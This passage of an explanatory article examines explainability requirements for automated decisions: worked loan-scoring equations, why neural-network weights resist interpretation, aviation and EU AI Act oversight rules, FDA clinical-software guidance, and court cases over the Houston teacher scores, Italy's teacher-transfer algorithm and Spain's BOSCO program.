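# Explainability requirements for automated decisions, and whether explanations can reach the underlying equations

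## What the equations of an automated decision are

Explainability requirements are rules that oblige the operators of automated systems to make those systems understandable to the people who supervise them or the people whose cases they decide. Courts, regulators, unions and professional associations have all asked for such rules, but they often mean different things by them. Some want a reason in plain words, while others want to understand the system itself. Because the system's output comes from a calculation, the most literal way to meet that second demand is to hand over the equations, though how much that would help depends on the equations.

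An automated decision-making system is software that makes a decision about a person or an operation, such as refusing a loan without human review, or recommends one to a human, such as a caseworker. Some laws have a narrower scope. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines the term broadly to include models that score or classify people, language models that write assessments or recommendations, and software agents that carry out a sequence of decisions for an operator.

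The core of an automated decision system is a model, a mathematical function that turns a case's data into a score, a class or a recommendation. The model's parameters are the numbers inside that function, such as weights, which developers set by hand or a training procedure learns from data. The system's underlying equations are the complete formula with the parameter values filled in. Anyone who has these equations and a case's data can recompute the output.

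### A refusal that anyone can check

Imagine a lender whose model uses two facts about each applicant: income, in thousands of euros a year, and the number of missed payments on earlier debts. It first computes a score:

z = −1 + 0.04 × income − 0.8 × missed payments

The score can be any number, positive or negative, so a second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

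The lender treats p as the probability that the applicant will repay, and approves the loan when p is 0.5 or more. (Statisticians call this kind of model logistic regression.)

An applicant earns 30,000 euros and has missed two payments. Income adds 1.2 to the score, the missed payments subtract 1.6, and the constant is −1, so z = −1.4. That gives a p of about 0.20, and the lender refuses the application.

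The applicant can learn from the equation alone why they were refused. Since p reaches 0.5 exactly when z reaches 0, the model reduces to one rule: approve anyone whose income is at least 25,000 euros plus 20,000 euros for each missed payment. With two missed payments, this applicant would have needed to earn 65,000 euros. With one, they would still have been refused (p would be about 0.35), and with none they would have been approved (about 0.55). If both missed payments belong to somebody else with the same name, the applicant can work out that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. An auditor can also see that place of birth is not in the formula.

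The equation doesn't show whether 0.8 is a sensible number. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, borrows a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. Asking *what* a system does means asking which output goes with which input, while asking *why* it does so means asking what regularity in the outside world the calculation tracks. The lender's formula fully answers the "what" question. For the "why" question, only repayment records can show whether people who have missed payments really do default more often, and by how much.

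### The same refusal from 5,569 numbers

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a small neural network. It takes 20 facts about each applicant and passes them through two "hidden" layers of 64 units each to a single output. A hidden unit does something simple. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (its bias), and passes on the total if that is positive or zero if it is not. Each weight and each bias is a parameter, and they are easy to count:

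- first hidden layer: 20 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 1,344
- second hidden layer: 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160
- output: 64 weights and 1 bias, or 65

The total is 5,569. The equation in general form is

p = σ(w₃ · g(W₂ g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

where x is the list of 20 facts, W₁, W₂ and w₃ hold the weights, b₁, b₂ and b₃ hold the biases, g replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ is the same squeezing step that the old formula used.

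The equation exists and fits on one line. A clerk with the parameter values could check any refusal on paper by doing 5,440 multiplications, which would take about 15 hours at ten seconds each. The clerk would get the same p as the computer but would learn nothing more about why the lender refused.

One problem is that a single weight no longer means anything on its own. In the old formula, a missed payment changed every applicant's score by 0.8. In the network, you can double the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing the output for any applicant, so a large weight does not show that an input is important.

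The effect of each fact also depends on all the others. For any one applicant, the units that output zero contribute nothing, and the calculation before the final squeeze reduces to a plain weighted sum of the 20 facts, much like the old formula for z. A person could read that sum, but it holds only until some change in the data switches a unit on or off. The next applicant may get a different sum, and the form of the equation doesn't guarantee that a missed payment counts against everybody. On paper, 128 units that are each on or off allow 2^128 combinations, a number with 39 digits. Not all of them can occur with 20 inputs, but those that can may still be far too many for anyone to read through.

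Zednik argues that knowing the parameter values does not remove the difficulty, because the parameters interact nonlinearly. Developers usually have the values, yet they are often the first to ask for further explanation. Trained networks can also represent abstract features of their data that do not correspond to individual parameters, so inspecting the weights one at a time would not reveal those features.

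Asking where the numbers came from does not help much either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes learning opacity, the difficulty of understanding how training produced a network, from the difficulty of understanding the network's predictions. One source of learning opacity is sensitivity to starting conditions. Training usually begins from random numbers, and a second run from different random numbers will generally end with different weights, even on the same data.

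This network is tiny by current standards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its language model Kimi K3 on the Kimi blog in July 2026 and gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, about 500 million times as many as the lender's network has. At 500 numbers to a page, the lender's parameters fill about eleven pages, and Kimi K3's would fill 5.6 billion. Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, the short piece of text that a language model handles at a time. The Kimi model card lists 104 billion active parameters per token, which is still about 19 million times the lender's total. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists no larger model among the open releases of September to November 2026.

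### Secrecy and complexity

*moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's parameters were published on 27 July as a 1.56-terabyte download. Anyone with enough storage can have the complete formula of one of the world's stronger language models, but it is too complex for any person to follow. The lender's original formula is simple enough for a teenager to follow, but if the lender kept it secret, the applicant would never see it.

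People who complain of "black boxes" often mean both that the equations are secret and that they are too complex to understand. These problems call for different remedies. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure will not make 5,569 interacting numbers intelligible.

Cofone and Strandburg think the debate has focused too much on complexity and too little on secrecy, which they call deliberate opacity. Organisations mainly defend this secrecy by saying that the formula is a trade secret, or that people who knew it would game it to get favourable decisions they do not merit. Both claims can be true, but an organisation can also use either to avoid scrutiny of its bias or mistakes. It can use complexity in the same way, because it chooses its model and therefore how complex that model is.

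They add that a lender with an inscrutable model can still disclose a good deal, such as the model's training goal, the data used, and the error rates for different groups of applicants. That is right, and this information is useful to anyone judging the system as a whole. It is less useful to the applicant with two missed payments, who would learn how often the network is wrong in general but not what led to this refusal.

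### What to explain, and to whom

An explanation of the lender's system could describe the full formula, how the system works in general, or the reason for one decision. The literature often doesn't distinguish between these. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) criticises researchers' interchangeable use of "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability". It separates "global" insight into a model's general behaviour from "local" insight into how the model handled a particular case.

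The distinction hardly matters for the two-fact formula, because a single line supplies the full formula, the general way it works and the reason for any one decision. For the network, these are three different things. The full formula is eleven pages of numbers. A statement of the general way it works might be "recent missed payments matter most, and income above 60,000 euros makes little difference", but somebody has to establish that by probing the model, and it will have exceptions. Explaining a single decision takes other methods. Feature attribution gives each of the 20 facts a share of the credit for the output, while a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the lender to approve. People want the summary and the reason because both are much shorter than the formula, but this is also why they can be wrong about it.

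The right aim depends on who is asking. Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only relative to a person who lacks the knowledge that would explain its behaviour. He applies this to a bank's loan-risk system. The employee who makes the final decision has to know that an output of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. The applicant has to know which factors counted. An examiner has to find out whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. In his account, none of them needs the weights for this, although the engineer who must repair the system may.

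Four audiences matter most in disputes over explainability. The supervisor, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, clinician or caseworker, is expected to check, accept or override the system's output. Supervisors handle case after case, sometimes with seconds to spare, and need to tell when the system has gone wrong. The affected person is the subject of the decision and may encounter the system only once, when they receive a refusal letter and have to decide whether to contest it. The worker representative, such as a union official who negotiates over software that assigns shifts or rates performance, has no counterpart in Zednik's list. Representatives speak for many affected people, so they care about the pattern across all of them and about what the employer will change next. The regulator or auditor also looks at the whole system, but may have months, expert staff, and legal power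 to see what the others cannot.

These audiences can have competing claims. Zednik finds it reasonable that European law may let applicants learn which factors led to a decision but not how the system calculated it, since the personal data belong to the applicant and the system belongs to the company. A union whose members' pay depends on such a system has reason to disagree.

These disagreements have produced five views on what the law or good practice should require. The first is that supervisors must understand how a system works, because otherwise they can't be expected to catch its errors. The second is that organisations must disclose the formula itself to the people it affects, or at least to those who act for them. The third is that a person affected by a decision should get reasons for that particular decision and a way to contest them, whether or not anyone sees the equations. The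 fourth is that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models, meaning those whose whole formula a person can follow. The fifth is that explanation may be the wrong thing to ask for, and that the effort should go into testing how often a system is wrong, and for whom.

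## The view that supervisors must understand how the system works

Pilots, air traffic controllers and clinicians usually remain responsible for a decision even when software recommended it. If a pilot accepts bad advice and an accident follows, investigators will ask why the pilot accepted it, and a court may too. People who hold this view think nobody should carry that responsibility without a matching understanding of the system.

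Pilots' organisations have stated this view most directly. In their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argued that as long as pilots, controllers and maintenance staff are accountable for the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, they must keep "a commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority" over the systems.

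One argument for the principle is about fairness. People don't normally deserve blame for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. A controller who can't tell good advice from bad can only accept or reject all of it without judging it, so it seems wrong to punish them as though they had judged it.

Another argument for this view is safety. The controllers' international federation, IFATCA, holds in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) that humans have to stay in the system to deal with situations its designers never anticipated. Someone who knows how the system arrives at its output may be able to work out what it will do in those situations, whereas someone who has only watched it work normally has to guess. ECA and IFALPA add that an AI system may produce a made-up solution at the limits of its design conditions, with no sign to the user.

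The principle applies only "as long as" the supervisor is accountable, so a regulator could satisfy it either by improving supervisors' understanding of the system or by reducing what they are accountable for. The pilots mostly ask for more understanding, while the controllers ask for both.

### What the pilots ask for

ECA and IFALPA want an AI system to present options, never a single fixed outcome. They say the pilot should see how the system selected the options and the level of confidence in them. The pilot should also be free to reject them all and able to override any automation that uses the system's output. Part of their concern is legal, because if a system shares in the decision, it may be unclear whether the pilot or the system is liable. Crews may then start making choices that shift liability away from themselves, even when another choice would be better.

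They also want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system. They consider "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board, in safety systems, in air traffic control and in maintenance, and they don't accept that calling a system "AI" could justify understanding it less well. They are uneasy when regulators talk about building "trust". They think trust should come from certification, training and accurate knowledge of a system's limits, and that users should keep challenging its outputs. They also want it to be possible to reconstruct what the system showed the operator at any given moment.

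### What the controllers ask for

IFATCA's Professional and Legal Committee wrote its working paper for the federation's annual conference in Abu Dhabi in spring 2025. The committee wants controllers to be able to understand the algorithms behind AI recommendations, but it adds that controllers do not want training in how to program the machine.

Controllers currently get no formal training in machine learning. The committee lists topics a syllabus could cover, including overfitting (when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones), data validation, the choice of training settings and the limits of models learned from data. It acknowledges that it has not decided how much of this controllers need or whether it should be compulsory. Its best precedent is radar, which transformed air traffic control in the 1950s. Controllers still learn the principles of radar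 theory and data processing, though they are not expected to be able to build a radar.

IFATCA's policy is that a controller isn't responsible when an automated system's resolution advisory, an instruction meant to keep aircraft apart, leads to a loss of separation. But the committee expects that if a controller disregarded the advice and two aircraft then came too close together, the controller would almost certainly bear the liability in practice, even if following the advice was optional. This gives controllers a reason to comply when in doubt. They can resist that pressure only if they could justify their doubt to somebody else afterwards, which is a good argument for letting them see the basis of a recommendation.

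The committee's proposed policy included little of this discussion. It repeated IFATCA's existing rules on AI and added one sentence requiring that controllers be aware of their roles and duties and that accountability for decision-making be clear. It did not require algorithms to be comprehensible, and it included no syllabus.

The existing rules allow AI only as decision support and call for a controller's responsibility to shrink in line with the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. A policy that IFATCA accepted in 2024 also calls for thorough training in AI systems and machine-learning algorithms, but does not specify how deep it should go. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2025) asks everyone involved in a design to discuss whether the AI or the controller is in control, but makes no formal policy proposal.

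Tying responsibility to the ability to intervene is sensible, but that ability has to mean more than having a working off switch. If controllers cannot recognise in time that they should use the switch, it mainly serves to keep them liable.

### What the demands mean for the mathematics

ECA and IFALPA define black boxes as systems "whose inputs, processing, and decision-making cannot be understood or traced". Anyone with the 5,569 parameters of the lender's small network can trace a refusal from the applicant's data to the output, but doing so doesn't help them understand the refusal. If tracing is enough, the rule excludes almost no network with known weights, but if people must also understand the processing, it excludes nearly every network large enough to be useful. The pilots' organisations probably mean the stricter reading, because they want operators to understand a system fully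 before it enters service.

Their demand for a confidence level is much easier to meet. Suppose a system recommends diverting to a particular airport with a confidence of 0.7. The number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of recommendations with that confidence turn out to be right. An auditor can check this by counting how many of 1,000 independent recommendations at that level were right. The total should be about 700, and chance would rarely move it by more than 30 or so. A total of 600 would show that the system is overconfident. The auditor doesn't need the equations for this, but the result is an average over past conditions, which may not include weather like tonight's.

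Showing "how these options have been selected" is harder, and the difficulty depends on what the model replaces. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes a function Collins has developed to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Pilots can learn what the network is supposed to compute, and engineers can compare its answers with the older algorithm's, even though neither can interpret its weights. A network trained only on examples of past decisions would have no such algorithm as a reference.

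The demand for equal certification standards goes furthest. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assumes that engineers can follow a chain from each written requirement through the design to the code that implements it. If a requirement calls for a warning below a certain altitude, an inspector can find the lines that produce the warning. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a neural network breaks this chain because its behaviour comes from a training process and weights that the requirements never specify.

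Some familiar checks also lose their meaning. Conventional testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and unexercised code is a warning sign. This measure is almost uninformative for a neural network, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, in *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, considers the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. Applying the existing standards unchanged would therefore keep most neural networks out of certified aircraft, which some pilots may think is right. The standards bodies have chosen to write new rules. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, set December 2026 as its target for ED-324, the first standard dedicated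 to AI.

### How EASA divides the explanation

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its AI concept paper. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It divides the audience for this information into two groups.

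"Operational" explainability is for end users, such as flight crews and controllers, who need to anticipate what the system will do and understand its decisions while they work. "Development and post-operational" explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who certify it, the staff who maintain it and the investigators who study accidents. EASA expects engineers and investigators to want very detailed transparency about the system's inner function, which it thinks could be useful to a developer but incomprehensible to an end user. IFATCA's committee, however, claims that end users, as well as developers, want a high degree of transparency about the internal workings.

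The concept paper turns the general idea into numbered objectives for the company applying for approval. Four of them show the sequence:

- EXP-01: list everyone other than the end users who needs an explanation, with their roles and expected expertise.
- EXP-02: state what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and help to show that there is no unintended behaviour.
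- EXP-03: choose and document the methods, which may explain the model as a whole or a single output. For an image-recognition network, engineers might look for the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, or use a saliency map, which marks the parts of one image that most affected the result.
- EXP-04: design the system so that it can indicate the level of confidence in an output, based on measurements or on a calculation of the uncertainty.

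EXP-04 gives the pilots much of what they want on confidence. Other objectives deal with what the operator sees. One example of their use is a British project in which AI agents control simulated aircraft in a digital copy of UK airspace. The project's paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026), applies EASA's guidance on keeping retrievable logs (EXP-09), giving information about goals (EXP-12) and ensuring that explanations are valid (EXP-17). The simulator can display the agents' plans as flight strips, the records controllers use to track each aircraft. Human experts assess the planning.

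A controller can understand such a plan without knowing any machine learning, and can compare it with what the agent does next. The plan doesn't show why the agent's model ranked it above another one, but for a supervisor deciding whether to step in, knowing what the agent will do over the next five minutes may well be more useful.

EASA acknowledges that its whole assurance process may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough. Where full insight isn't achievable, Bezzecchi and colleagues report, it expects additional safety measures. EASA also limits where companies may use machine learning. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at grades A or B, so it has accepted part of the pilots' case against black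 boxes.

### Who decides and who answers

The larger disagreement between the pilots and EASA is about authority. EASA sorts AI into levels. At Level 1, the system assists a human, who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions itself, while the human oversees and can override it. Level 3 covers advanced automation, with remote human monitoring or none.

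The pilots' demand for options and never a fixed outcome fits only Level 1. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, ECA cautions against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. Yet in Issue 02 EASA holds that a Level 2 user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", as under current practice. A pilot could therefore be fully accountable for a decision while having only partial authority over it, which the "commensurate" principle rules out. Better explanations might narrow that gap, but they would not restore the pilot's authority.

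EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If no user is present, an operational explanation can't help anyone at the time, but engineers and investigators would still need their own explanations.

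The concept papers are guidance for early applicants, and the rules are coming in stages. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. EASA told Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators "understand the system's limitations and can safely intervene when necessary", which is a narrower aim than understanding the system's processing. The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation, so a pilot's knowledge of a certified system should stay accurate from one flight to the next.

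A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date. EASA's terms of reference for the work list, among others, the regulations on aircrew and on the licensing of air traffic controllers, which are natural places to settle how much machine learning a controller must know. But in its summary of recent deliverables for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03, and no second proposal. EASA asks there for a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context", which does not answer IFATCA's question about the syllabus.

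### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

Outside aviation, the AI Act itself sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 13 sets out what the provider, usually the developer, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

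Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. The provider must supply it in such a way that this person can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
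- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

A caseworker could have all of this without ever seeing a weight. The drafters chose "capacities and limitations" as the thing to understand, and a provider can describe those for a model that nobody can read. The article still demands a good deal. A caseworker who sees only "high risk" on a screen, with no idea when the score tends to be wrong, does not understand its limitations. (Article 86 gives affected people a separate right to an explanation.)

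Articles 13 and 14 apply indirectly to aircraft and air traffic systems covered by EU aviation law. Under Article 108 of the Act, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes certain aviation rules, which is why EASA is writing its own rules.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit and benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On 13 May 2026, the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise text amending the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus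 on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A European caseworker who supervises a benefits model therefore can't yet rely on Article 14.

### The independent-review test for clinicians

American law comes closer to requiring supervisors to understand a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain diagnostic signals. It must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software for decisions about a patient.

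If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug because the patient's kidney function is below a published threshold, the doctor can look up the guideline, check the laboratory result and reach the same conclusion without the program. If a network calculates an 83% risk of sepsis from hundreds of items in the patient's record, the doctor can still examine the patient and form an opinion, but that doesn't check how the network arrived at 83%.

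The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the test, revised its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling clinicians the software's intended use, its inputs, the logic or methods behind it in plain language, the data used to develop it and its validation results. It also recommends telling them about gaps in the particular patient's data, such as a missing test result. The FDA doesn't ask for the parameters. Under the revision, the agency now intends not to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, including independent review.

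Whether a summary is enough depends on what "basis" means. A good summary may be enough, even for a complicated model, if the basis is the medical evidence and the patient's data, but a summary of the method falls well short if the basis is the calculation that led from this patient's data to this recommendation. The FDA leans towards evidence and data. That reading is workable, though a clinician may review the literature behind a model and mistake this for checking its output.

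Software that fails the test can still be legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. In effect, Congress has the regulator do more of the checking when the clinician can't check the recommendation. This is a more practical version of the responsibility argument than a rule that every supervisor must understand every system.

### Equations, or limits and failure modes?

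Pilots already rely on modern navigation systems that combine satellite and inertial measurements using mathematics that most crews don't know. They learn which sensors the system uses, how it signals a fault and what to use if it fails. Few people would say that not knowing the mathematics makes it unfair to hold pilots responsible for navigation.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show which gaps in a supervisor's knowledge are dangerous. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. False sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. MCAS was conventional software whose logic could be explained in a paragraph. The first crew needed to know what triggered it, what a faulty sensor would do and how to switch it off,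 but the source code would not have helped them. Before the second crash, Boeing had sent out a bulletin on the procedure to follow, so even relevant knowledge may not be enough when a crew has little time and many alarms.

The comparison with avionics supports teaching supervisors a system's limits and failure modes rather than its equations, but flight crews can do without the equations partly because engineers have read them. An engineer could examine the logic of MCAS, work out what would happen if the sensor failed, and put the answer in a manual. Nobody can go through a large network's weights and produce a complete list of the conditions under which it fails. Its makers have to find its limits by testing, and they may miss a failure that depends on an unusual combination of inputs, so the list of limits a supervisor learns has an unknown number of gaps.

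More theory would not fill the gaps. A controller who understands overfitting knows that a model may fail on unfamiliar traffic, but not which traffic will cause it to fail. IFATCA's human-machine specialists ask designers a better question, which the committee repeats: what knowledge and skills does the operator need to manage the technology in normal and abnormal situations? Most supervisors will need to know the system's known limits and the signs of failure, and they will need something independent to check the output against and enough time to check it. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations of individual outputs help with this.

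If a system's makers can't provide these things, teaching the supervisor about neural networks is a poor remedy. A regulator can keep the system out of the task, as EASA does at grades A and B, or the law can move liability to the people who built the system or chose to install it. IFATCA's policy of reducing controllers' responsibility is in line with the second approach. So is the US Federal Aviation Administration's AI roadmap, which places accountability with the designers and developers, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

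## The view that the formula must be disclosed

Supporters of disclosure think nobody should have to take an automated decision on trust. Someone whom a system has refused or dismissed usually has only one result to judge it by, whereas a supervisor has more. On this view, people can check a decision only if they can recompute it, so those affected, or their representatives, need the formula, the weights or the source code (the program as its developers wrote it).

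Their best argument concerns errors that an honest explanation would miss. Suppose a programming mistake makes the lender's original two-fact system count every missed payment twice. An applicant who earns 50,000 euros and has missed one payment should get a score of 0.2 and the loan, but the software computes −0.6 and refuses. The lender honestly explains that the refusal was due to income and a missed payment. The applicant checks their file for a mistake and finds none, because the file is correct. Anyone who calculates the score from the formula will notice the error, which also affects every other applicant with a missed payment.

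Another argument for disclosure concerns public bodies. If a ministry's software decides who gets a benefit, the ministry applies the rule in the code, whatever the statute says. If the code is secret and differs from the statute, the state is enforcing a rule that the public has never seen.

Few teachers or benefit claimants could audit a program themselves, but a union can hire a statistician. That is why unions and campaigning foundations, more than individuals, have brought the best-known cases.

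### Houston's secret scores

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by "value-added" scores, which are meant to show how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with its EVAAS system and kept the code secret, even from the district. The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued in 2014. They asked the court to stop the district from using the scores to end teachers' contracts, but didn't ask for money or for the code.

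SAS describes the general equations in a white paper, though it runs several versions and Houston's may have differed. For tests that pupils take every year, the teacher model treats a pupil's score as a sum:

score = average + effects of the pupil's teachers so far + unexplained remainder

One of the paper's examples is a boy called Eric. Teacher A taught him maths in third grade and teacher D in fourth. In fifth grade, E did 80% of the teaching and F the other 20%. His fifth-grade maths score is therefore

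average + A + D + 0.8 × E + 0.2 × F + remainder

where each letter stands for that teacher's effect. Nobody knows these effects in advance, so the software estimates them all together from the test records of all the pupils.

It also assumes that each teacher is average until the data show otherwise. In a simplified case with one class and one teacher, this means multiplying the class's average shortfall by

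n × T / (n × T + S)

where n is the number of pupils, T is the variance of teachers' effects and S is the variance of the remainders. Say T is 9 and S is 225. If a class of 25 scores 6 points below expectation, the multiplier is 0.5 and the teacher's estimated effect is −3. If a class of five falls short by the same amount, the multiplier is one sixth and the effect is −1.

Dividing the score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, then gives an index. In this example the standard errors are about 2.1 and 2.7, so the teacher with 25 students gets −1.4 and the teacher with five gets −0.4. Houston rated an index from −2 up to −1 as "below" and one from −1 up to 1 as "no detectable difference", so only the first teacher would have been rated "below".

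According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district treated teachers with scores of about −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15% of them. The union's president identified twelve members whose contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or accepted reassignment without termination proceedings.

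Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, showing what share of each pupil's teaching was credited to them. The district admitted that nobody could replicate a score from this information. The union's expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and couldn't replicate the scores either. The district didn't audit the scores. It told teachers that it would not recalculate one person's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's.

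The court compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned those dismissals because the laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. The court decided that Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

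The court ruled before trial and allowed only the claim about fair procedure to proceed, which concerned whether anyone could check the arithmetic behind the scores. It rejected the claim that the scores were too poor a measure of good teaching to be lawful, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

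The two sides settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that the district would pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for firing teachers. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the ban lasts as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The local union's president said this ended the practice in Houston because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

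The court held that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact", so nobody had to publish the formula. This neatly answers the intellectual property objection, since a company may keep its formula secret even though a public employer may not dismiss people based on it.

The case also shows that the formula alone would have been of little use. The model's designer, William Sanders, told Education Week (2008) that researchers had duplicated and tested his model in three studies, although he had never shared its computational algorithms. But recomputing one teacher's score is harder than duplicating a method. To estimate E's effect in Eric's equation, you need the effects of A, D and F, and those depend on the scores of other pupils, whose other teachers matter too. A teacher would have needed the exact code and many children's test records, which a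 district can't simply hand out. A union's expert might reasonably see both under a confidentiality order.

### Italy's "knowable" algorithm

Italian teachers went to court over a simpler program, which the education ministry used to assign teachers to posts across the country after a 2015 school reform. The program applied fixed rules about rank, preferences and vacancies, and was not trained on data.

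A teachers' union asked for the source code of the transfer program. The ministry described how the program worked but withheld the code, partly because of the developer's intellectual property. In March 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio ruled for the union. It treated the software as an administrative document, to which the union had a right of access, and didn't accept the ministry's description as a substitute for the code.

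The better-known ruling came in April 2019 from the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Teachers complained that the software had sent them to distant provinces, or to types of school they had not asked for, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court did not object to automating routine assignments, but it held that the algorithm must be "knowable", including who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The court found that the teachers' inability to understand how the ministry had distributed the posts was enough to make the procedure defective.

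The court also wanted the technical formula to come with an explanation of the legal rule it implements, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Disclosure in Italy therefore means providing both, which is more useful than providing either alone. Teachers can learn from the explanation what the program should do, and an expert can use the code to check that it does so.

In December 2019 the Council of State also rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality. It held that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public authority accepts the transparency this requires. Disclosure is fairer to teachers than secrecy, and it need not be unfair to suppliers, who know the condition when they bid and can charge for it.

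### BOSCO and the security objection

Spain offers vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether an applicant qualifies. BOSCO applies fixed rules, and a published decree sets out what those rules should be.

Civio, a foundation that monitors Spanish public authorities, had built its own online eligibility calculator. Valdivia (2022), who discloses a tie to Civio's legal team, reports that some users were refused the discount even though they appeared eligible on the calculator. In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, any other documents showing how it worked, and its source code.

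In February 2019, the national transparency council granted access to everything except the code. That year Civio found significant errors that kept eligible people from receiving the discount, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. Civio found these errors without the code, which slightly complicates the argument for disclosure. It had a public rule, a second program that applied the same rule, and people for whom the two programs gave different results. It could not tell whether there were other errors that none of its users had encountered.

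Two courts then refused access to the code, in 2021 and 2024. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, sets out their reasons in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The lower courts held that public bodies, like companies, can own intellectual property in software, and they relied on a government technology official's report about security. An attacker who studied the code might find an unknown flaw and exploit it unnoticed. BOSCO connects to tax and social security databases and handles information about applicants' disabilities and whether they are victims of gender-based violence, so a break-in could do serious harm.

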